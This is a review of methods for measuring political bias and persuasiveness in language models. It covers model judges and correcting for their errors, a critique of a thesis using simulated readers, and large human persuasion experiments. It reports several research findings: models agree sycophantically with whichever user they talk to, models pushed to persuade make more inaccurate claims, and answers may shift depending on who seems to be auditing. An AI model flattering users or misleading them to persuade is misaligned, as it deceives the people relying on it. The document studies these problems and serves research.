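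This kind of difference may affect readers and listeners. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a model held spoken conversations about feminism and argued for an assigned position. Its rhetorical techniques and persuasive effect differed with the position. When the model had no instruction to persuade people, they also moved towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. The paper suggests that a model argues more coherently for positions that match its training. That is plausible, but the difference might also have arisen because one side's case was easier to make to those participants.

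### Positions that appear only after several turns

Most of these tests use a single request, which suits writing tasks but can make an evasive model look neutral. Nogueira and colleagues had a second model play a user in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics. In one version, the user asked for the tested model's opinion and became more insistent with each turn. In the other, the user debated the topic without asking for an opinion, and a judge inferred the tested model's position from what it conceded or disputed.

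Pressing the models repeatedly got them to take a position. When the user favoured neither side, the 13 models had taken a position in 96% of the direct conversations by the fourth turn. In the debates, they had done so in only 8% of cases after the first turn, but by the fifth the rate was similar to that in the direct conversations.

These answers may not reveal a settled view, because demanding that a model pick a side brings back the forced choice that makes questionnaires unreliable. To check for this, Nogueira and colleagues repeated each conversation with a user who agreed with the claim and another who disagreed. If the model endorsed the claim with all three users, they treated this as its own position. If it agreed with whichever user it was talking to, they called it sycophancy. The median model gave sycophantic answers on 50% of topics when the user asked for an opinion and on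 79% when the user argued. In a sample of 289 conversations, only 31.5% kept the same verdict from the first turn to the last.

Individual results are noisy. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, only 79% of the verdicts matched. A claim about one model on one topic therefore needs several runs, though averages over many topics are steadier. A model's answers may also depend on who appears to be auditing it.

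### Three ways to score a text

The cheapest method at scale is a classifier built on text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content have similar lists. The researcher computes embeddings for posts that people have labelled as for or against a proposal, then trains a simple program to separate the two groups. A model judge needs only written instructions, while a human panel needs recruits, payment and time. The eight models Röttger and colleagues studied produced roughly 25 million texts, which would take one person over 200 working years to read at one minute per text.

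| Method | Main cost | Strongest use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | Labelled examples for each topic | Many texts similar to the examples | Neutral or unfamiliar texts |
| Model judge | A small charge per text | Direction of stance on almost any topic | Reacting to names, style or context |
| Human panel | Readers' time | How people perceive a text | Disagreement among readers |

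Classifiers have trouble with texts that differ from their training examples or fall between their categories, like the neutral statements about abortion in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study. In a related approach, Faulborn and colleagues retrained an existing language model on 1,320 hand-labelled answers. It performed very well when its confidence was at least 90%, so they discarded everything below that level, about a third of the data. Ambiguous and balanced answers are presumably more common among the discarded texts, so removing them would make the models being studied look more opinionated than they are.

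Classifiers can also be politically biased. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, trained two classifiers on labelled news articles and found that one called too many articles left-wing and the other too many right-wing, so they averaged the two classifiers' scores. They also had language models write articles from the summaries of 2,100 real ones, and subtracted each original's score from that of the generated version. This removes an error that is the same for every article, such as scoring everything 0.1 too far to the left, but not one that arises because the classifier treats machine-written prose differently from the journalism it was trained on.

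Human panels have problems too. The two people who labelled 500 texts for IssueBench disagreed on only 14, but both had helped write the paper and knew the categories well. Anthropic found that human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a pairwise exercise like its automated test.

Measuring how a text comes across to readers requires a panel. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived popular models as left-leaning. A short instruction made many models seem more neutral to users. Perceived slant depends on the readers as well as the text, so a panel should include people from both sides, and the researcher should report each side's ratings separately.

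### How well model judges agree with people

Most recent studies use language models as judges, partly because these models can handle a new topic without new training examples. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), for example, a judge model classifies another model's reply to a politician's social media post as supporting or opposing the post.

For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues tested 13 models as judges against the 500 human labels. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, had an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 would mean no missed or wrongly assigned labels. It almost never mistook support for opposition. Most of its errors confused texts that are *only* on one side with texts that are *mostly* on that side, and merging those categories raised its score to 0.88. A judge like this is well suited to measuring slant but less reliable for measuring one-sidedness, since a model that deletes the only concession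 in a draft moves it from "mostly" to "only".

Agreement between models' scores and human ratings also depends on the material. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), the scores of five models accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation in people's ratings of 250 news segments. Chat models' answers can be much harder to judge. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between three judges' average score and human ratings of 100 answers, or about 39% of the variation. This was a deliberately hard test, because the answers came from the condition in which the judges agreed with one another least.

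Two judges can agree closely overall but poorly on one topic. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges gave the same label to 93.9% of 27,828 answers, and their stance scores correlated at 0.92 overall but only 0.40 on gun control. On climate change, the judges often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus as fact amounts to taking a position, which is a dispute about how to define bias. The paper excludes answers the judges disagreed on from its stance analysis. It also repeats its main analyses with each judge alone, and nearly all the results hold.

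Agreement between two judges doesn't show that their verdicts are correct. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, more often than people did, but they were using different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was a polite non-answer, or when one side's essay had clearly deeper arguments and better evidence. Claude rated such pairs as not even-handed. Unequal effort creates slant in these cases, so whether the test detects it depends on the choice of judge.

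### What pulls a judge's score away from the text

Some judges misplace the political centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test that runs over several turns, used three judges chosen for their different leanings and gave them three control texts. On a scale where positive means left-wing, the left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5. The judges barely differed on the balanced text, so adding more judges like them would not have helped. One control text per category is very little evidence, but the check is easy to run and worth copying with more texts.

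Names can also change a score. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted different names into sentences whose wording settles the correct label, such as one in which someone's funding claims collapse under scrutiny. Across 16 models, labels tended to be more favourable for left-wing politicians than for right-wing ones, and the effect was greater in larger models. A judge with this bias could rate an essay as biased simply because of whom it mentions. The remedy is to hide the names and score the texts again, though in *Poli-Bias*, masking the countries changed the scores only slightly.

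Labels showing who wrote a text also affect judges' scores. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored texts higher on average when they were labelled as the work of a rival company's model, while Gemini scored them lower. The size of the effect varied with the document. These results do not fit the simple theory that judges favour their own model family. Researchers should remove such labels, including those in file names.

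A judge's earlier verdicts can influence later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 11 models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either alone or after a run of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts. The answers shifted towards the earlier verdicts. The shift was small on average, but about twice as large for items the model was already uncertain about. Five earlier verdicts shifted the answers as much as fifty did. If a researcher scores all the supporting essays in one conversation and all the opposing ones in another, this effect could produce a difference between the sides. Scoring each text in a fresh conversation avoids this.

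Style is probably the most serious problem for research on persuasion. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored flat assertion higher than honest doubt, and a judge with similar training may rate confident writing as well balanced, or as biased. Messy writing can also distort scores, as the title of *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) suggests, so part of the measured shift between a rough draft and its AI-edited version may come from the cleaner writing.

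### Correcting for a judge's errors

Many studies report a bias ratio, the share of outputs that a judge labels as biased. Suppose that 20% of a model's ordinary texts are biased, and that the figure is 40% when the model tries to persuade. The judge catches 80% of biased texts but also flags 30% of fair ones. For every 100 texts, it will report:

- ordinary texts: 0.8 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 16 + 24 = 40
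- persuasive texts: 0.8 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 + 18 = 50

The true rate of bias has doubled, but the reported rate has risen by only a quarter. The reported rate was too high both before and after the increase, because the judge had many fair texts to flag by mistake, but the excess shrank from 20 points to 10. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that whether a judge overstates or understates a problem depends on how common the problem is. This judge overstates bias when the true rate is below 60% and understates it when the rate is higher.

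If the error rates are known, the correction is simple:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the ordinary texts this gives (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20, and for the persuasive ones (0.50 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.40. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the reported-rate equation for the true rate. The catch rate is also called sensitivity, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. The formula requires the judge to flag biased texts more often than fair ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states.

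Researchers estimate the error rates from texts that people have labelled, and small errors in those estimates can greatly change the corrected figures. With 100 fair texts, an estimated false-alarm rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points. If the real rate were 35%, the corrected figures would be 11% and 33%, and bias would have tripled. If it were 25%, they would be 27% and 45%, a rise of about two thirds. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are close together, since the formula then divides by a small number.

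The margin of error for a corrected rate should therefore include the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example. It used a judge to find overlapping comments in scientific reviews. The judge had caught 61 of 70 overlapping pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 pairs that did not overlap. The paper redrew both rates and the sample of papers at random 10,000 times and recalculated the result each time.

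Low reported rates need particular caution because the judge may be missing defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in customer-service conversations, and shows that a near-zero rate from such a judge is very weak evidence that defects are rare. OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT traffic also depends on the share of biased answers its grader catches. If the grader caught only one in five, the true rate could be up to five times the reported one.

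The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in both sets of texts, and persuasive writing may well break this assumption. Suppose the true rate of bias is 20% in both sets, but the judge flags 42.5% of the fair persuasive texts because their prose is forceful. Out of 100 persuasive texts, it will flag 0.8 × 20 + 0.425 × 80 = 50. The reported rates are again 40% and 50%, but this time only the style differs. No formula can distinguish these two cases from the judge's reports alone.

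Human labels from both sets of arguments can help correct for the judge's errors. One method uses them to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each set. Another starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. For example, suppose people find bias in 20% of a random 200 texts, while the judge finds it in 42% of the same 200 and 40% of the full set. The sample was probably slightly more biased than the rest, so subtracting the judge's 2-point difference from 20% gives an estimate of 18% for the full set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version of this method that chooses how much weight to give the judge.

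A study that relies on a judge should run at least these checks:

- Have people label a random sample from each model, side and condition, without knowing which is which, and publish the catch and false-alarm rates for each.
- Rewrite some fair texts in more confident prose without changing their content, and see whether the judge flags more of them.
- Write matched pairs of texts that make equally strong cases for opposite sides, and see whether the judge gives them mirror-image scores.
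- When the judge compares two answers, show each pair in both orders.
- Repeat the analysis with a judge from a different company, and report any topic on which the conclusion changes.

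## Testing persuasion and bias with simulated audiences

A stance score describes only the text, so measuring belief shift requires readers. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and showing them propaganda raises ethical problems, so some researchers use language models as simulated readers. Roy gives both reasons in the Eindhoven thesis, which measures persuasion as well as bias.

### The persuasion experiment

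Roy used nine openly available models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They were small even by 2025 standards, with between 1.8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model served both as a "convincer", which wrote arguments, and as a "skeptic", which read them.

Roy also had the models play 18 personas, each with 11 attributes, including age, profession, income, religion and political inclination. He divided the personas into three groups of six, and they argued only with others in their own group. Those in the first group had almost nothing in common, and included a Ghanaian fisherman and a Russian AI researcher living in Germany. Those in the second group shared about half their attributes. Those in the third shared about 90%, and several were Japanese software engineers aged around 30.

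The arguments concerned roughly 1,500 tweets on Russia's war against Ukraine. Roy calls them propaganda, but the dataset they came from also contains ordinary tweets, and Roy does not mention removing these in the thesis. The convincer could argue for or against a tweet, depending on its persona.

Before and after reading each argument, the skeptic answered five questions. Two used a five-point agreement scale, one asking whether the tweet was true and the other whether it was false. Two asked the same things as yes-or-no questions, and the last was a plain "true or false". Roy scored each question by using software to calculate how likely the model was to give each possible answer, then taking a weighted average. "Belief" here means only this score. For example, if the five points on the scale count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the model gives them probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 30%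 and 10%, the score is 0.525.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Each skeptic therefore produced five scores before the argument and five after it. Roy compared the two lists using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The thesis gives the example of a reader who firmly rejects a tweet and then comes to accept it. The scores change from (0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9). The scores at the start of each list are answers to "is it false?", and those at the end are answers to "is it true?". Answers to five separate questions are not a probability distribution, so the first step is to divide each list by its total (2.3 and 2.7) to make it add up to 1, and the second is to average the two lists.

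| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.348 | 0.304 | 0.217 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| After | 0.074 | 0.111 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 0.333 |
| Midpoint | 0.211 | 0.208 | 0.201 | 0.192 | 0.188 |

The next step measures how far each list is from the midpoint. For every entry, multiply the value by the logarithm of its ratio to the midpoint, then add up the results. The first entry in the "before" row gives 0.348 × ln(0.348 ÷ 0.211) = 0.174, and the whole row gives:

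0.174 + 0.116 + 0.017 − 0.069 − 0.064 = 0.174

The "after" row comes to 0.157. The divergence is the average of the two totals, or about 0.166.

Identical lists score 0, and the highest possible score is ln 2, about 0.69. Those figures assume natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the example scores 0.239 and the maximum is 1. Roy does not state which base the thesis uses. The thesis may also report the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.41 here, because that is what the usual function in SciPy, a popular Python library, returns.

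This makes absolute scores hard to interpret. Roy counts a model as sufficiently persuasive if it scores at least 0.15, and says that studies have linked this threshold to changes in human behaviour, such as whether patients take their medicine. Roy cites no such study, and one seems unlikely to exist, since the score depends on these particular questions and on the probabilities a model gives to its answers.

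### What the score leaves out

Swapping the two lists in the example gives the same score, 0.166, so movement away from the argument also counts as persuasion. If the argument supported the tweet, a reader who went from believing the tweet to rejecting it would get the same score as one who went from rejecting it to believing it.

Roy adapted the method from a task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and the original did not have this problem. By Roy's account, the model in that task always argued in favour of a statement, and the score was the same divergence, counted as positive if agreement with the statement rose and negative if it fell. If half the readers move towards an argument and half move away by the same amount, the signed scores average zero, but the unsigned scores average as much as if every reader had moved towards it by that amount. Restoring the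 sign in Roy's experiment would first require a stance score for every argument, because the convincers chose which side to argue.

The divergence also gives far more weight to extreme answers. A reader might move from mild disbelief to mild belief, answering 0.4 on the three "true" questions and 0.6 on the two "false" ones before the argument, and the reverse afterwards. That change scores only 0.019. A reader who goes from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1 also changes sides, but scores 0.36, about 19 times as much. A model that tends to give near-certain answers could therefore look much easier to persuade than one that gives less certain answers.

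Roy planned to measure the share of interactions in which the reader switched sides, which is simpler and avoids part of this problem. The results chapter does not report this share.

### Readers varied much more than persuaders

The most persuasive model, Mistral-Nemo, averaged about 0.15. That is about 26% more than the least persuasive model, which must therefore have averaged about 0.12. The averages for readers ranged from about 0.04 for DeepSeek to about 0.25 for Phi-3-mini. The range across readers was about seven times as wide as the range across persuaders.

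| Model | Parameters (billions) | Rank as persuader | Rank for resistance as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 3 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 1.8 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Roy expected larger models to be more persuasive but rightly rejected this hypothesis, since the second-smallest model ranked third and one of the two largest ranked eighth. Roy also reports a strong tendency for persuasive models to be easily persuaded themselves, and suggests that flexible reasoning explains both traits, but this conclusion is less well supported. Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini fit the pattern, but Llama 3.1 ranked second for persuasiveness and third for resistance to persuasion. Across all nine models, the correlation between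 the two rankings is only −0.22, which could easily be chance.

Sharing a background with the reader made little difference. Scores were about 1.6% higher in the group of near-identical personas than in the group with nothing in common, a gap of roughly 0.002. Roy treats this as a sign that the simulation reproduces people's known tendency to be more open to persuasion by those who resemble them. But the thesis's appendix concludes that results for individual groups show no reliable trend. The groups also contained different characters, so any real difference might be due to the Japanese engineers rather than their similarity.

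The appendix also appears to contain errors. For six pairs of models, the scores are the same to six decimal places whichever model was the persuader. For example, Qwen 4B persuading Qwen 14B has the same three scores as Qwen 14B persuading Qwen 4B. This is almost impossible unless someone copied the numbers. The effect of Qwen 4B's arguments on Qwen 14B is also 0.01 or less in the main text but about 0.10 in the appendix. Five of the six pairs are within the Qwen family, which Roy used to study the effect of size, so his findings about size need rechecking.

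### The missing control

The prompt for the skeptic's second set of answers was several hundred words longer than the first. Adding text to a prompt can change a model's answers even if the text is unpersuasive or irrelevant. The obvious control is to give the skeptic an equally long passage about something else, such as a recipe, and measure how much its answers change. Roy's study did not include this control.

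The control could change the main result. If Phi-3-mini scored 0.22 after a recipe and 0.25 after an argument, while DeepSeek scored 0.01 and 0.04, the arguments would have added about 0.03 for each reader. The large difference between the readers would then reflect how sensitive each is to extra text.

In the appendix, all nine persuaders changed Phi-3-mini's answers by between 0.246 and 0.264, averaged over the three groups of personas. The three models that Roy ranks as the best persuaders had the three lowest scores with this reader, and the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, had the highest. These differences are small, but it is odd for the most easily persuaded reader to respond least to the best arguments. It makes more sense if almost any text would have changed the answers by about 0.25.

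Low scores are also ambiguous. DeepSeek's model learned to reason at length before answering, but Roy's method measures the probabilities of its answers without letting it reason first. The arguments may have had little effect on the model, or the probabilities may be poor predictors of what it would have concluded after reasoning.

Studies with people often include this kind of control. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), some participants rated a claim on a topic such as social media, then discussed an unrelated question, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Participants who discussed the claim itself with GPT-5 changed their ratings significantly more, although the reported totals imply that the control group had only nine people.

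### Bias under an instruction to agree

For the second part of the thesis, Roy had Mistral-Nemo, the top persuader, reply to about 650 online comments from a dataset called ToxicBias. About 80% of the comments in the dataset show bias against a group, such as women or a religious minority. The comments came from users with the same 18 personas, and the model wrote three replies to each combination of comment and persona.

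The prompt had four versions. Two told the model to agree with the user's viewpoint and elaborate on it, and two were neutral. In each pair, only one prompt described the user's persona.

Four other models then judged whether each reply was biased. A set of three replies counted as biased if a judge labelled at least two of them biased, and the bias ratio is the share of sets counted as biased. Averaged over the judges, the ratio for comments about gender was about 0.33 under a neutral prompt and 0.43 under an instruction to agree. For comments that targeted more than one group, it reached 0.41 under the same instruction. The ratio rose least for comments about LGBTQ people, from 0.20 to 0.22.

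The gender comparison changes both the instruction and the persona, because only the neutral prompt included a persona. The instruction probably still had an effect. Neutral prompts, with or without a persona, mostly gave ratios between 0.24 and 0.34, so the ratio would probably have risen by at least 0.09 if neither prompt had included a persona. The LGBTQ comparison kept the persona constant, and the ratio rose by only 0.02.

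Counting sets of three replies can also magnify a difference. If the replies in a set were independent, a rise from 38% to 45% in the share of biased replies would become a rise from 32% to 43% in the share of biased sets. Real replies to the same comment tend to resemble one another, so the distortion is probably smaller. Reporting the share of individual replies would avoid this problem.

The judges disagreed widely. DeepSeek flagged up to 90% of the replies about gender and race when the model had instructions to agree, while Qwen 1.8B flagged almost none under any prompt. Roy chose the four models that had been hardest to persuade as judges, reasoning that the rhetoric in the replies would sway them less. But DeepSeek and Qwen 1.8B had been the two most resistant of all nine readers, so resistance to persuasion evidently doesn't make a model a reliable judge. Qwen 1.8B may have struggled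 to understand the texts in both parts of the study.

It is unclear whether the average ratios include Qwen 1.8B. If they do, leaving it out would raise the gender figures to about 0.44 and 0.57. Nobody labelled a sample of the replies by hand, so there is no way to identify the most accurate judge or correct for the judges' errors.

Even if every label were right, the experiment would mainly show that the model followed instructions. A model that agrees with a biased comment will usually write something biased, so it is perhaps surprising that the ratio rose by only 10 points. The experiment used a neutral prompt as its baseline, so it also doesn't show whether replies were more biased than the comments they answered. A reply that restated a prejudice in milder words would count the same as one that invented statistics to support it.

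### Persuasiveness and bias across models

Roy predicted that the most persuasive model would also be the most prone to biased replies when instructed to agree, and considers this confirmed. The evidence can't support that conclusion, because Mistral-Nemo was the only model tested for bias. Its ratio rose, but the ratios of the other eight models might have risen as much or more. Mistral-Nemo's rank as the most persuasive model is also uncertain, because the average scores of the top three persuaders are within 0.002 of one another in the appendix figures.

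A proper test would put all nine models through both experiments, but with so few models, only a correlation of about 0.67 or more would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Comparing many arguments by the same model, some more biased than others, would be a more informative way to test whether biased arguments change more minds. The thesis can't make this comparison either, because neither experiment measured both the bias and the persuasiveness of the same text.

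### Whether simulated readers respond like people

Simulated readers are not known to react as people do. In one passage of the thesis, Roy calls the change in a model's answers a validated proxy for real persuasion, citing a study by Breum and colleagues on arguments about climate change. But that study also found that people gave more weight to factual knowledge than simulated readers did, as Roy notes in the literature review. Roy is more cautious in the list of limitations, which includes the need to check the results with people.

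*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models, each playing the original poster, read every reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

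The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best, GPT-5.5, was only slightly better than the rest. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so averaging over several simulated readers would not remove the error.

Small changes in the set-up had large effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, but only about 20% when it had to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. This is relevant to Roy's results because all the skeptics there were playing a character.

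Models and people both favoured longer replies and ones with links, but they differed on other features. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Assertive wording was slightly more persuasive to people but made no clear difference to the models. This is a problem for research on bias amplification, because a confident tone is one of the main things that training seems to exaggerate, and a simulated audience might miss its effect entirely.

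This test was demanding because the models had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written. Chen and colleagues did not check how well other people could predict the same reactions. A study of persuasion usually needs only the average effect of each kind of argument, which may be easier to predict than one person's response.

But simulated readers can get averages wrong too. Moore and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a deliberately weak persuader that only repeated, in one sentence, that the claim was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary language model playing the reader changed its score by an average of 0.076 more after the repetition than after GPT-5's arguments. In one case, its score jumped from 0.03 to 0.92 after the repetition but barely changed after GPT-5's arguments. Nobody tested the weak persuader on people, but it seems safe to assume that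 it would not have been more persuasive than GPT-5.

The choice of reader also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues ranked the one-sentence persuader against five leading models from early 2026. It came second with the ordinary simulated reader and first with a version of that reader whose prompt described how the relevant beliefs relate to each other. It came last with a third reader, which used a separate probability model to track its beliefs.

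The most troubling finding for research on slant is that simulated readers have their own leanings. One reader's belief that felons should regain the right to vote rose from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued for it. When the belief started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against it, it did not change. Over 27 claims, the gap between the two directions averaged 0.154 for the ordinary simulated reader and 0.236 for the one with the belief description. A researcher could easily mistake the reader's greater willingness to accept one side for the model's greater skill in arguing for it.

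Another test by Moore and colleagues provides some evidence in favour of simulation. They matched simulated readers to real people with similar starting beliefs and compared their final beliefs. The average error was between 0.143 and 0.145 for the three kinds of simulated reader, and 0.151 when other people were used as the predictors. On this measure, simulated readers predicted a person's final belief as well as other people did. However, the test covered a single claim and 76 people. In the same project, about half of the participants whose beliefs were tracked through the conversation hardly changed their minds, so a simulated reader that stayed near its starting belief would often have been close to correct.

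The simulated reader with the separate probability model did best on most of these tests and may be a real improvement. GPT-5.4 also rated how human the replies looked, and gave this reader's 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people's and about 64 for the other simulated readers'. But a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5.4 wrote this reader's replies, which may have raised their score. The people in the study faced only GPT-5 as a persuader, so nobody yet knows whether this reader would rank different persuaders as people do.

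Researchers still test the newest models on simulated audiences. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well recently released models could persuade other models. They found that reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations, and they developed a training method that cut the resulting changes of opinion by up to 62%. These results are direct evidence of how models influence one another, which matters as more of them exchange messages without a person involved, but they do not show that the newer models would persuade people more.

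## Testing human readers: persuasion, accuracy and differences between the sides

Experiments on people are still the best way to find out whether a model's text changes minds. The largest so far date from 2025 and 2026, and most test conversations with a chatbot instead of single texts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, while a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.94 points more. (By these figures the conversation was 48% more persuasive, though the paper reports 41%.) Results for chatbots may therefore overstate what an edited post can do.

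### Designing the experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's argument for a sugar tax persuades people. Participants rate their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100, read the argument, and then rate their agreement again. If the average rises from 45 to 53, the argument may not have caused the whole 8-point increase, because answering a question twice can change the answer and some participants will guess what the researcher hopes to see. The researcher therefore randomly assigns other participants to read an equally long text on an unrelated topic instead. If their average rises from 45 to 47, the effect of the argument is 8 − 2 = 6 points.

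Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, but dropouts can undo this. If readers who find the argument irritating close the survey before the second rating, those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it was. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of their participants to dropout. They repeated the analysis assuming that none of these people had changed their minds, and their main results held.

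The control group has to experience whatever the researcher wants to rule out as a cause. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the voice study about feminism, control participants recorded a short statement of their own views. This controls for the effect of thinking about the subject, but not for the effect of talking to a friendly machine. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, control participants chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. This controls for the effect of the chat, but not for the effect of thinking about the subject.

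Researchers need to measure readers' opinions directly, because asking readers how persuasive they found a text doesn't reliably show how much it changed their views. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people who like a message are often the ones it persuades, but making a message more likeable doesn't necessarily make it persuade more people. In the voice study, participants found the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although it moved their opinions much further in one direction than the other.

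If the model's case for the sugar tax moves people by 6 points and its case against moves them by 3, the model may argue better for the tax, or the tax may be easier to defend. Comparing this gap with the gap between arguments written for each side by equally skilled people would help to show which.

To test whether *added* slant persuades, researchers need to compare versions of the same text that differ in little else: a person's draft, a model's exaggerated rewrite, and a rewrite that improves the prose but keeps the stance score. If the two rewrites are equally persuasive and both beat the draft, the clearer writing explains the gain. Experiments with AI-edited paragraphs come closest to this design. The big chatbot studies don't use it, so they can show what makes a model persuasive but provide little direct evidence about bias amplification.

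Follow-up surveys measure whether the change lasts. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The AI Security Institute's team contacted 2,782 of its participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. One conversation evidently has a small lasting effect, though the effect may be different for people who talk to chatbots every week.

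### Does pushing a model to persuade make its case worse?

The main source of evidence on this question is a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. The researchers told each model which position to defend and which of eight strategies to use, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or supplying plenty of facts and evidence. The conversations lasted 9 minutes on average.

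The fact-heavy instruction worked best. Models given it moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with the control group, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. In the journal version, Hackenburg and colleagues report that this added 2.3 points, or about a third, to a base of 7.3 for two openly available Llama models. The 51% gain in the abstract seems to refer to the smaller Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. With commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

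An automatic fact-checker with web access rated 466,769 of the models' claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, which counted as accurate, but the fact-heavy instruction lowered this share in the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with that instruction and 78% with other instructions. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

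Training had mixed effects:

| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with a reward model picking replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models after imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The largest fall in accuracy came with OpenAI's own update to GPT-4o. Outsiders don't know what the company changed, so this comparison can't show that training for persuasion was the cause. The reward model is a better test of that, and it lowered accuracy slightly.

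The number of claims also matters. In the conditions that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. A person in the most persuasive conditions would therefore have read about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

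The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of this volume, since a model that has to keep producing facts will presumably run out of those it can state reliably. To see whether falsehoods help to persuade, the researchers told the larger Llama model to make information up. This didn't make it more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

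The researchers did not score slant, so a chatbot that listed 25 true facts for a sugar tax and none against it would get a perfect score from the fact-checker.

### Why models out-argued champion debaters

The AI Security Institute's study compared models with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the three experiments on political opinions, all the models had the fact-heavy instruction, and their average effect was about 12.9 points.

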